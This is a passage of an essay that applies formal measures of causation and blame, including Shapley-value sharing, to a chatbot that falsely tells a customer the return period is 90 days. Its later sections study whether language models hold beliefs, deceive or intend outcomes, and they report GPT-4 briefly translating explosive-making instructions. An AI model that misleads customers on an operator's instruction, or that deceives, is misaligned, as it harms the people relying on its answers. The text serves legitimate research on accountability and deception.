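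Beckers offers no formula for blaming the act itself. The developer's δ of 0.95 could serve, since it does not depend on what actually caused the belief, but both δ and the developer's degree of blame fall to 0 if the developer was certain that the retailer would write the false instruction. A developer therefore gets 0 on every measure so far if it knew that its model's habit would be preempted. This seems too generous if it also knew that the retailer was dishonest.

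A graded measure of causation could avoid a score of zero. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* scores two enemies of a desert traveller, one of whom poisons his water while the other shoots his canteen. In a version where the poison is unreliable but does kill the traveller, the poisoner scores 5/24 (about 0.21) and the preempted shooter 7/48 (about 0.15). But when the traveller instead dies of thirst, the poisoner still scores 1/8, which the paper says "records no responsibility for the death". A score above zero is therefore not always a reason to hold someone responsible.

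Beckers's later work does not change the verdict. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) defines a cause as something the outcome depends on in a suitably simplified model, where the analyst has removed some causal links and left open what they would have contributed. In the story of Suzy and Billy, if the link from Billy's rock to the bottle is removed, the bottle might have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. No permitted simplification makes Billy's throw a cause. The backup case has the same structure, so the training is still not a cause. Beckers's website lists later papers on causation and harm, but no revised definition of responsibility.

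Excusing the developer seems right if the question is only who misled this customer. But Beckers accepts that some responsibility does not require causation, such as a captain's for whatever happens on the ship, and a developer might have a similar responsibility for its models. The excuse also covers only customers whose retailer wrote a false instruction. If five of 100 retailers deploying the model write one, the habit misleads customers at the other 95, and the developer is responsible for each of those false beliefs to a degree of 0.95 + 0.95α.

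## Blame in groups: coordination and the Shapley value

If the developer and the retailer are each certain of what the other will do, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure assigns no blame to either of them in the either-enough case, even though together they could have prevented the false belief. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first measure how much blame the group bears for not coordinating on something better, and then divide that blame among its members.

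### A hundred fishermen

Their main example is a version of the tragedy of the commons. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and if at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he overfishes too and takes what he can, and by the end of the year the fish are gone.

One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine others overfish, which he considers very unlikely. His δ, which measures how much his act raised the probability of the outcome, is therefore close to 0. Nobody can fault his beliefs either, because he correctly predicted what happened. Yet the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame. Thompson introduced the term *problem of many hands* in 1980 for the difficulty of assigning responsibility to the members of such a group.

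### What coordination would have cost

The easier it would have been for a group to coordinate, the more it is to blame for failing to. If no two fishermen speak the same language, they bear little blame for not agreeing on a limit. Fishermen might coordinate by persuading politicians to cap the catch, or by paying for sensors that record how much each person takes. Friedenberg and Halpern consider only whether such steps were feasible and what they would have cost, not whether the fishermen would have wanted to take them.

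A causal model of all the possible lobbying and bargaining would be very hard to build. Friedenberg and Halpern leave it out and represent each feasible attempt at coordination by its result, which is a new epistemic state. After installing sensors, for example, each fisherman might overfish with some lower probability. Let E₁ be the epistemic state without coordination and E₂ one that a group G could have brought about. Then

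δ = max(0, Pr(outcome in E₁) − Pr(outcome in E₂))

and the blameworthiness of G relative to E₂ is

δ × (N − max(*c*(G, E₂) − *c*(G, E₁), 0)) / N

Here *c*(G, E) is the expected cost to the group of bringing E about, including the cost of what its members then do. N again sets how much costs count. The group's blameworthiness is the highest value over all E₂ that the group could bring about at finite cost. For one agent who can simply decide what to do, this is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure.

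A group can do anything that a smaller group within it can do, so Friedenberg and Halpern require the larger group to be at least as blameworthy. This also ensures that no member gets a negative share when the blame is divided.

Choosing whose beliefs to use is harder for a group than for one agent. A hundred people have no single epistemic state, so the assessor must use either one member's beliefs or the beliefs society thinks a reasonable person would have had.

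A group receives less blame when coordination costs more, so a company could reduce the group's blame by making coordination harder. For example, a developer that gives its customers no way to report invented policies raises the cost of working with them to fix the problem. An assessor can prevent this by using what coordination would have cost if the developer had set up a reasonable reporting channel.

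### Three axioms and one formula

Friedenberg and Halpern then set three conditions, or axioms, for dividing the group's blame.

- **Efficiency.** The members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Renaming the agents does not change their shares, so two agents in the same position get the same share.
- **Strong monotonicity.** If an agent adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one situation as in another, its share in that situation is at least as large.

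Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only one rule satisfies all three. It is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. For n agents, the share of agent *j* is

Σ [(|G| − 1)! × (n − |G|)! / n!] × [gb(G) − gb(G without *j*)]

where the sum runs over every group G that contains *j*, |G| is its size and gb is its blameworthiness.

The factorials count the orders in which the agents can join a group one at a time. When *j* joins, the group may be able to prevent more than it could before, so its blameworthiness rises by some amount, possibly 0. Agent *j*'s share is the average of this rise over all n! orders.

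Suppose each of the 100 fishermen is certain to overfish and coordinating costs nothing. The fish survive if at most nine people overfish, so 91 have to hold back. A group's blameworthiness is therefore 0 if it has fewer than 91 members and 1 otherwise. If the fishermen join the group in random order, each is equally likely to be the 91st, so each gets 1/100 of the blame.

The group's blame is now 1, but each fisherman's is still only 0.01, which may disappoint anyone who thought it wrong for each to have almost no blame. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the group's blame, so a hundred equal shares must be 0.01 each. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is nearly the same, 1/91, because 90 other fishermen would have to hold back before one more doing so made the difference.

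The two measures differ more in elections. If the cost of switching votes is zero, the Shapley value distinguishes a 1–0 vote from a 100–99 vote, as Chockler and Halpern had hoped. It gives the single voter 1 and each of the hundred winning voters 1/100. But the share depends only on how many people voted for the winner, not on the margin, so each of the winner's voters gets 1/11 after an 11–0 vote and 1/6 after a 6–5 vote.

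### The committee that rejected its own bill

Friedenberg and Halpern work through a case with costs and uncertainty. A committee of seven votes on a bill that needs four votes to pass. All the members want it to pass, but some would rather vote no if it will pass anyway, for outside reasons such as their constituents' opinions. Five vote no and the bill fails.

Agent 1, who voted no, believed that each of the other six members had a 0.6 probability of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could have applied social pressure at a cost of 100 each, which would have raised every other member's probability of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. Agents 2 and 3 also voted no, and each differed from her in one belief.

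| Agent | Cost of changing her vote | Effect of pressure, per member applying it | Committee's blame | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5 points | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 500 | 5 points | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 3 points | 0.317 | 0.079 |

The committee's figure for agent 1 comes from all seven members applying pressure. Each of the other six would then have voted yes with probability 0.95, and the bill's chance of passing would have risen from 0.544 to 0.998. That makes δ about 0.453. The pressure costs 700, and the published figures fit N = 5,000, so the discount factor is 0.86 and the result is 0.390.

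In this plan agent 1 still votes no, because the cost of changing her vote outweighs what the change adds. Her vote matters in smaller groups. If she joins first, nobody else is applying pressure yet, and her best option is to apply pressure and change her vote, which raises the blameworthiness from 0 to 0.196. If she joins last, she adds only 0.003. Her average contribution over all seven positions is 0.073.

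Agent 2 had less to lose by changing her vote, so her share is larger, although the committee's total is the same. Agent 3 thought pressuring the others would be less effective. This lowers the committee's blame because it was less able to change the outcome, but it slightly raises her own share because her vote mattered more when the others were harder to persuade. Agent 6 had the same beliefs as agent 1 but voted yes. She still gets a share of 0.022 because she too could have pressured the others.

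The shares in the table have no meaningful sum, because each is based on a different agent's beliefs. Efficiency holds only when all the shares are based on the same beliefs and costs. On agent 1's beliefs, for example, the other six members get about 0.053 each, and those shares and hers add up to 0.390.

### The chatbot's shares

In the chatbot example, suppose first that changes and coordination have zero cost and that the false belief was certain as things stood. A group's blameworthiness is then 1 if its members could have prevented the belief and 0 otherwise.

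| Case | Developer alone | Operator alone | Both together | Each party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Either-enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

When both factors are needed, the company that joins first can prevent the belief alone, so it gets all the blame in that order. In the other two cases, the company that joins second gets all the blame. Each company joins first in one of the two orders, so its average share of the blame is 1/2 in every case.

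The developer is therefore no longer excused in the backup case, even if it was certain that the retailer would write the false instruction. If the developer gives that instruction a probability of *p*, its share is 1 − *p*/2 in the either-enough and backup cases, so expecting dishonest customers can never reduce its share below 1/2.

However, the result no longer reflects how the sentence came about. The group measure depends only on what the two companies could have prevented, so it gives the same result in the backup case as in the either-enough case. Baier and colleagues, who also divide responsibility with the Shapley value, accept this, as their verdict on Suzy and Billy showed. Someone who thinks responsibility for an outcome requires having caused it will find 1/2 too harsh for the developer.

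If each company's share is calculated from its own beliefs given earlier (0.05 for the false instruction and 0.8 for the trained habit), the developer's share in the either-enough case is 0.975 and the operator's is 0.6, the same as their degrees of blame. In the both-needed case, the shares are 0.025 and 0.4. These are half the degrees of blame, because the other company could also have prevented the same harm.

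Costs can give the two companies unequal shares of blame even if both are certain of the facts. Suppose again that retraining costs an extra 60, an honest instruction costs an extra 5, and N = 100. If both factors are needed for the outcome, the cheapest remedy is to change the instruction, and the group's blame is 0.95, of which the developer gets 0.2 and the retailer 0.75. If either factor is enough, the companies have to make both changes, which cost 65, so the group's blame is 0.35 and each gets 0.175. If negotiating the changes costs another 10, each gets 0.125.

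### Adding an AI system that can refuse

Now suppose that the AI system is a third agent, which could have refused to make the false statement regardless of its training and instructions. (Whether a language model really could refuse this way is a separate question.) Costs are again zero.

When both factors are needed, any one of the three could have prevented the false belief alone. Whoever joins the group first therefore gets all the blame in that ordering. Each is first in a third of the orderings, so the Shapley value assigns each 1/3 of the blame.

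When either factor is enough to produce the belief, the AI system could still have prevented it on its own, but the developer and the operator could have done so only together. The three agents can join the group in six orders, and in each order all the blame goes to the agent whose joining first makes prevention possible.

| Order of joining | Agent that makes prevention possible |
|---|---|
| AI, developer, operator | AI |
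| AI, operator, developer | AI |
| developer, AI, operator | AI |
| operator, AI, developer | AI |
| developer, operator, AI | operator |
| operator, developer, AI | developer |

The AI system gets 4/6, or 2/3, and each company gets 1/6. The backup case gives the same shares.

Baier and colleagues get this split in a story about a road accident. Three victims need help, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first helps and the others do not, but the fourth would have helped if the third had. So the third bystander could have saved both remaining victims by her decision alone, while the second and fourth could have done so only together. She gets 2/3 and they get 1/6 each. Baier and colleagues attribute her larger share to her failure to set an example for the fourth.

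Blaming the bystander most seems fair, but in the chatbot case the same arithmetic gives both companies a reason to say that the system could have refused. If the assessor accepts this, each company's share drops from 1/2 to 1/6. If the system had no alternative, it adds nothing to any group, so its share is 0 and each company's share is 1/2.

### When better behaviour brings more blame

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies how to divide blame within teams that make a series of decisions. The blame to divide is the gap between the reward the team could have expected and the reward its actual behaviour leads to. The paper shows that the Shapley value violates *performance monotonicity*, the condition that an agent's blame should not rise when it behaves better and everyone else behaves the same.

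In the counterexample, two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if one agent chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2. Every other combination earns 0.9. Agent 2 chooses 0.

If agent 1 also chooses 0, the team earns 2 less than it could have. Either agent could have closed the gap alone by choosing 2, so each gets a blame of 1. If agent 1 chooses 1 instead, the team earns 0.9 and the gap shrinks to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer improve the result, so agent 1 gets all 1.1 of the blame, more than before, even though its choice made the team better off.

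The same thing can happen with the chatbot. In the both-needed case, each company's share is 0.50. Suppose the developer replaces the trained habit with one that misleads 55% of customers whatever the retailer writes. The chatbot now misleads fewer people, but the developer's share rises to 0.55 and the retailer's falls to 0. This is defensible as a judgment of who could have protected the customers who are still misled, since only the developer could have. But it creates a bad incentive, because the developer would get less blame for leaving the more harmful model in place.

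Choosing another rule does not solve the problem by itself, because no rule can satisfy performance monotonicity along with efficiency, symmetry and the condition that an agent who adds nothing to any group gets no blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this with the same counterexample. Efficiency and symmetry fix agent 1's blame at 1 before the change. After the change, agent 2 must get 0, so agent 1's blame rises to 1.1.

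The Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power from the 1960s, averages what an agent adds to every group of the others, giving each group equal weight. The Shapley value instead averages over the orders in which agents can join. The two give the same results for two agents, but with more agents the Banzhaf shares can add up to more than the total blame, which violates efficiency.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule called *average participation*, which also gives up efficiency but never assigns too much blame in total. For every possible group, it splits the group's blame equally among the members who add something to at least one group. An agent's blame is its average share across all groups, counting 0 for those it does not belong to. In the either-enough case with an AI system that can refuse, the three rules give these results.

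| Rule | AI | Developer | Operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Average participation | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

In the counterexample, average participation lowers agent 1's blame from 1 to 0.73 when the agent behaves better. Triantafyllou and colleagues guarantee this only if the same agents matter before and after the change, a weaker condition than performance monotonicity.

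Average participation also separates two of the chatbot cases that the Shapley value treats alike. With only the two companies, it gives each 1/2 of the blame in the both-needed case. In the either-enough case, where the companies could have prevented the harm only if both had changed, it gives each 1/6 and leaves two thirds of the blame unassigned. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to handle coordination failures. In a four-agent simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that the total blame under average participation shrank as more agents had to change together, while the total under the Shapley value stayed the same.

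Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider an assessor who must estimate how the agents behave. Wrong estimates can lead to too much blame, so they propose giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. This protects the innocent, but it leaves more blame unassigned as the evidence gets worse, and they acknowledge that too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. An operator that kept no record of its instructions might benefit from this rule.

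### Several actions by the same agent

The same three researchers later turned from a team's average performance to the causes of particular outcomes. Their paper *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote into the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it. But the assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

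Their own definition does not count the bodyguard's choice as a cause. It also counts an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined alternative. A developer could be in the bodyguard's position if it trained its model to refuse false statements about refunds and a retailer, knowing this, wrote a false statement about returns instead.

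Their second change removes a way for agents to lower their own scores. An assassin poisons a glass of water and would have poisoned it later if he had not already done so. The version of Chockler and Halpern's measure that they start from gives him responsibility 1/2, because he would have to change two actions for the victim to survive. Without the backup plan, he would get 1. Their rule gives him 1 in both cases, since an agent's own backup plan should not reduce its responsibility. Similarly, a developer should not be able to halve its responsibility by having a second faulty model ready in case it withdraws the first.

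They tested the definitions on simulated card games between teams of two. Correcting the causes found by the older definitions changed the players' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on how they calculated responsibility. Their program searched through all the alternative moves, which is feasible only in small games. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for causes, which explores a sample of the alternatives.

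The number of actions also matters in Alechina, Halpern and Logan's work on team plans, which was the starting point for these calculations. Suppose a plan needs four tasks, and it fails because one agent omits three of them and another omits one. The four omissions together are the cause, so the agents' degrees of responsibility are 3/4 and 1/4. The Shapley value gives each 1/2, because neither could have saved the plan alone. If the first agent's three tasks had been split among three agents, each of the four agents would get 1/4, so the shares depend on how the assessor draws the boundaries between agents.

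### Two cars on a snowy road

Sometimes a group cannot rule out harm even by coordinating. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars approaching a junction in the snow. If it brakes, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. The cars crash unless at least one stops. In the example, neither brakes, and they crash.

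The probability of a crash is 1 if neither car brakes, 0.2 if only the first does, 0.6 if only the second does, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both do. If the first car brakes, the probability falls by 0.8 when the second does not brake and by 0.48 when it does. The first car's responsibility is the average of these, 0.64. For the second car the reductions are 0.4 and 0.08, so its responsibility is 0.24.

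The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have existed even if both had braked, and Mu and Najib assign it to nobody. If both cars brake and still crash, each has a responsibility of 0. This treats bad luck sensibly, including the randomness in a language model's replies. If the best training and instructions would still have left a 2% chance of a false statement about returns, the companies would have at most 0.98 to divide.

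Mu and Najib attribute the first car's larger share to its greater ability to stop. This explanation works if the second car had poor grip through bad luck, but it is less convincing if the second car's owner had neglected the brakes, because the neglect would then reduce that car's responsibility for the crash. An assessor could deal with this by treating maintenance as an earlier action with its own alternatives. If a developer says it could not have corrected its model in time, the assessor could likewise treat a choice to build a model that was hard to correct as an earlier action.

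Unlike Friedenberg and Halpern, Mu and Najib define the value of a group by holding its behaviour fixed and letting everyone else do their best to prevent the outcome. When costs are zero, however, both methods always give the same Shapley shares. Mu and Najib also use the shares to predict behaviour by calculating which strategies are stable if each agent weighs its expected reward against the responsibility it would bear.

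### Does all the blame have to go to someone?

Under efficiency, a group's blame is the sum of its members' blame. Cooper rejected this in 1968. As Friedenberg and Halpern retell his argument, the taste of a good stew depends on how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient is responsible for a definite fraction of it. Likewise, a group may do wrong without any member being to blame for a particular part of the wrong.

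The both-needed case resembles the stew, since neither the trained obedience nor the false instruction misleads anyone alone. The share of 1/2 comes from the symmetry axiom, which treats the companies alike because either could have prevented the harm. It does not measure how much each contributed to the sentence. Cooper may therefore be right that contributions cannot always be divided, but the Shapley value divides the opportunities to prevent the outcome, which can be compared even when contributions cannot.

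Someone must also bear the undivided blame. A company or a government can do so, but the hundred fishermen are not obviously a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) suggests treating a group as one agent when we can predict what it does by assuming that its joint actions are rational and goal-directed. The fishermen seem to fail this test, because a single rational owner of the lake who wanted fish next year would not have emptied it. A developer and a retailer that never discussed the chatbot's instructions would probably fail it too. If only the members can answer for the harm, leaving the blame undivided nearly excuses everyone.

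The law can divide liability less strictly than efficiency requires. Under *joint and several liability*, one defendant can be made to pay the full damages and must then try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern think the more reasonable explanation is that the law has aims besides matching penalties to blame. The alternative is to treat each defendant as fully to blame, so that the shares add up to more than 1. Blame becomes relevant again when the defendant who paid seeks repayment.

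There is some support for using the Shapley value at that stage. According to Friedenberg and Halpern, Ferey and Dehez (2016) applied it to cases in which the damage from each person's act depended on what others had done earlier, and found that the results fitted some earlier court decisions. But courts may also consider how far each defendant departed from accepted standards, which the group measure does not include. A court might well assign a larger share to a retailer that lied than to a careless developer, even where the formula gives each 1/2.

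Suppose the false return period costs the customer $100, and the retailer and the developer are jointly and severally liable. The customer can collect the whole amount from the retailer, which can then claim $50 from the developer. If the assessor adds an AI system that could have refused, the system's 2/3 share in the either-enough case is $66.67, which it cannot pay. The customer can still collect $100 from the retailer. The companies' own shares are equal, at 1/6 each, so if they split the system's share in the same proportion, each still pays $50.

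## Whether the AI can be blamed: options, beliefs and intention

The Shapley value gave the AI system 1/3 or 2/3 of the blame, but only by assuming that the system was an agent that could have refused. The degree of responsibility doesn't need this assumption because it scores events, but blameworthiness applies only to agents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula needs a list of acts the agent could have chosen, the probabilities the agent gave to their results, and the cost of each act. An assessor can look for these in a company's records and ask its employees about them, but it is much less clear where to find them for a language model, or whether they exist.

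### Could the model have refused?

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's causal models, an agent's options are the possible values of an "action variable", and whoever builds the model chooses those values. If an analyst lets the chatbot's reply be "90 days", "30 days" or "I don't know", the formula will produce a score whether or not the chatbot could really have given the replies it did not give. In a footnote, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the debate about determinism and free will and assume that agents always have choices.

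Beckers wanted a definition that would apply to current AI systems, so his control condition requires only that the program was running correctly. By this standard the chatbot controlled its statement in all three cases, since the software ran without a fault. But a ticket machine that prints the wrong price because someone typed it in also meets the condition. Beckers has to use his condition on beliefs to exclude the ticket machine, so the control condition rules out very little.

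The opposing view is that a language model has no options, because its training, its instructions, the conversation and a random draw together determine its reply. In the both-needed case, S = T and I, so S must be 1 when T and I are both 1. The analyst can set S to 0 by an intervention, but nothing in the equation lets the chatbot do so.

This argument would also leave the developer and the retailer without options, because the context determines T and I just as T and I determine S. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model of the trolley problem, an exogenous variable determines whether the agent pulls the lever, but he still has two options. If earlier causes do not remove a person's options, they do not remove the chatbot's either, so anyone who wants to treat the two differently needs another test.

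*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there is an agent, because it would go left if it learned that the cheese had moved.

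To make this exact, they give every variable in a causal model a second variable, its *mechanism*, which specifies how it depends on its causes. In the mouse's case, one mechanism sets how often the mouse slips on ice, another sets how often the cheese is on the right, and a third is the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. If the mouse's rule changes when an experimenter changes the first two mechanisms, the choice of direction is a decision.

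A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The finished program no longer adapts, but training in a different environment would have produced a different program.

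Suppose that promising 90 days started to drive customers away. The retailer would rewrite its instruction once it noticed, so it passes the test. The chatbot's parameters no longer change after training, but a language model can adapt to what it reads. If the chatbot stopped making the claim once someone described the new situation in its instructions, it would pass too. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, argue on these grounds that OpenAI's GPT-4 comes close to being such an agent. If the chatbot repeated the claim whatever the consequences, only the chatbot together with its training process could pass. The developer runs that process, so it would be natural to blame the developer.

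The verdict depends on how the analyst sets up the model. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any variable counts as a rational agent if we assume it values all results equally. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings. Kenton and colleagues add that if a model omits a decision but includes its direct effects, their method labels those effects as decisions. An analyst who left out T and I could conclude that the chatbot decided to mislead the customer, when the retailer made that decision. Passing the test is also not enough for blame, since the mouse passes it too.

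### Error and lying

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to its 90-day claim being false, and expects the customer to believe whatever it says. If it says 90 days, the customer ends up with a false belief with probability 0.1. If it says it doesn't know, the probability is 0. So δ, the increase in the probability of the outcome, is 0.1, and without costs the model's blameworthiness for the false belief is 0.1.

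That score depends on "I don't know" being an option. If the model had to state a limit of either 30 or 90 days, the answer "30 days" would, by its own probabilities, have had a 0.9 chance of misleading the customer, and δ is 0 relative to that answer. The model is therefore to blame for hiding its doubt, not for failing to give the correct limit.

The statement's degree of responsibility is still 1, because the limit was in fact 30 days and the customer believed the chatbot. Its degree of blame is 0.1, because the statement causes a false belief only in situations where the claim is false. Beckers's formula gives 0.1 + 0.1α, where α is the weight he puts on having caused the outcome.

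If the model had been certain that the limit was 30 days, its blameworthiness would have been 1. The words and their effect on the customer are the same in both cases, so only the model's belief distinguishes an error from a lie in the formula. The difference is one of degree, with no threshold at which an error becomes a lie. A model that has no idea what the limit is and answers anyway scores 0.5.

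The 0.1 describes the model's belief, not the probability that it will say "90 days". A model firmly instructed to say 90 days may do so almost every time, even if it would give the true limit in another conversation. An assessor therefore has to estimate the belief some other way.

### Do language models have beliefs to measure?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why this is hard. The three Google DeepMind researchers looked for clear examples of deceptive and honest replies to test deception detectors on. They concluded that researchers do not yet have the examples they need, because labelling a reply as deceptive requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals.

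One difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes instead of making it lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this claim, so they think the prompt probably changed its belief about its own identity. A retailer's instructions can mislead a model in the same way. If the return limit is 30 days but the instructions read "Our return period is 90 days", the model has little reason to doubt them, and its blameworthiness for misleading the customer is close to 0. If they read "The limit is 30 days, but tell customers 90", its blameworthiness is 1. In the running example, I = 1 covers both wordings, and the retailer is equally dishonest in both.

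Roleplay also makes it hard to judge what a model believes. MASK, a test of honesty in language models, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding documents and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, and included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The test would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. When they told models playing MASK characters to stop roleplaying and describe themselves, the models almost always did.

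A chatbot might likewise treat "You are a friendly assistant at a shop with 90-day returns" as a part to play. That could reduce the model's blame, but not the retailer's. An actor's audience knows that the play is fiction, but the customer actually wants to know how long she has to return a coat.

A false statement may also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical. The trained habit in the either-enough case could be a similar reflex, with the model making up a return period whenever it lacks one, without estimating whether the figure is true.

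Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An explicit plan to deceive in that text is usually good evidence of intent, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the model did not intend to deceive, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Smith and colleagues think that the beliefs of current models are difficult to establish at best, and that at worst there may be no fact about what those models believe. The model's blameworthiness would then be undefined rather than low, because the formula would be missing an input.

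### What would refusing cost a model?

Saying "I don't know" appears to involve no effort, strain or danger for a chatbot. If we set the cost to 0, nothing reduces the chatbot's blame, and a model that knew the limit was 30 days is fully blameworthy. A shop assistant who told the same lie because she feared losing her job would be blamed less. The chatbot is then more blameworthy than she is because it has nothing to lose, which seems the wrong way round.

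One could instead treat the rewards used in training as the model's utility. Suppose training penalised disobedience, so that refusing an instruction lowers the model's utility by 60. With N = 100, the blameworthiness of the model that knew the truth falls from 1 to 0.4. But the developer chose the penalty, so it could make its own model less blameworthy by training it to be more obedient. It is also doubtful that a model loses anything by refusing after training, when it no longer receives rewards.

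Kenton and colleagues' experiments could in principle reveal what a system is trying to achieve, by finding which variables its behaviour responds to for their own sake. That would help specify the utility function but would not settle the value of N. No such value is needed for Beckers's degree of responsibility, because it leaves costs out.

### Would the agent still act if the outcome were settled?

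Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blameworthiness, which does not depend on it. They start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome.

Their definition has two steps. An agent *intends to affect* a set of variables by doing *a* if:

- once those variables have the values that *a* would give them, some alternative is at least as good for the agent as *a*; and
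- this is not true of any smaller part of the set.

The agent then *intends to bring about* a particular value of those variables if it thinks *a* could result in that value and expects that value to be the best of the possible results. A variable may also qualify as part of a larger set, so the definition covers people who act for several reasons at once.

Under the second step, a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation did not intend the death. She operated to affect whether the patient lived, but death was the worse of the two results.

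Suppose the retailer gains 10 if a customer believes in the 90 days, and loses 1 in expected complaints if it writes the false instruction. When both factors are needed and the retailer knows about the training, the false instruction is worth 9 to it and an honest one 0. If the customer were going to believe in the 90 days whatever happened, an honest instruction would be worth 10, which is better than 9. So the retailer wrote the false instruction to affect the customer's belief, and since the false belief is the result it prefers, it intended to mislead her.

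The developer may be different. Suppose it trained the model to sound confident because users like confident answers, and the model invents policies as a by-product. The developer would have trained the model that way even if customers were going to hold false beliefs about returns anyway, so it did not intend the false belief, even though its δ in the either-enough case was 0.95.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define when an agent intends an *act*. The agent must have at least two options, so someone with epilepsy does not intend a seizure. Someone who obeys a gunman intends to obey only if the analyst lists refusing as a real option. Whether the chatbot intended to make its statement therefore depends partly on whether it could have refused, which is disputed, as discussed earlier.

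### Testing a model's intentions

Ward and colleagues found two problems with the step that picks out the best result. In their example, a recommender system earns reward when a user watches videos. The best result for the system is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but the system cannot influence whether this happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system still intends the user to watch while asleep, and it does not intend the ordinary viewing that was its reason for choosing the videos.

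On Ward and colleagues' own definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other act would make that act as good as the one the agent chose. They apply the guarantee only in cases where the agent's act affects the outcome, so an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot affect.

This brings back the weakness of the but-for test. In the either-enough case, a retailer that is certain its model will mislead the customer anyway does not count as intending to cause the false belief, even if it welcomes that belief. The result is less troubling here than it was for blame, because a retailer that thinks its instruction will change nothing has no reason to write it in order to mislead.

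Ward and colleagues also turn their definition into a behavioural test that doesn't require knowing the system's utility function. The tester guarantees an outcome and observes whether the system acts differently. In one trial, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user to seek help. In another trial, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user said "banana", but continued if the user said "apple".

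A third trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, but Ward and colleagues offer two others. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. This is the problem Smith and colleagues describe, in which changing the prompt also changes the model's beliefs.

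To test the chatbot's intention, a tester could add to the prompt that this customer will still believe the limit is 90 days whatever the reply. If the chatbot switched to the true limit, that would be some evidence that it had been trying to mislead her. If it still said 90 days, causing her belief was not, by itself, its reason for saying so, and it may have been following the instruction. In that case, the retailer could be the only party that intended the false belief, although the chatbot produced the words. Other experiments vary what the listener already knows.

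### Deception in structural causal games

Deception adds conditions about belief to intention. Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors defined it for *structural causal games*, which are causal models with decisions and utilities for several agents. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, one agent deceives another about a claim if:

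1. the first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision;
2. the second agent believes the claim, and it is false; and
3. the first agent does not believe the claim.

Here, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false.

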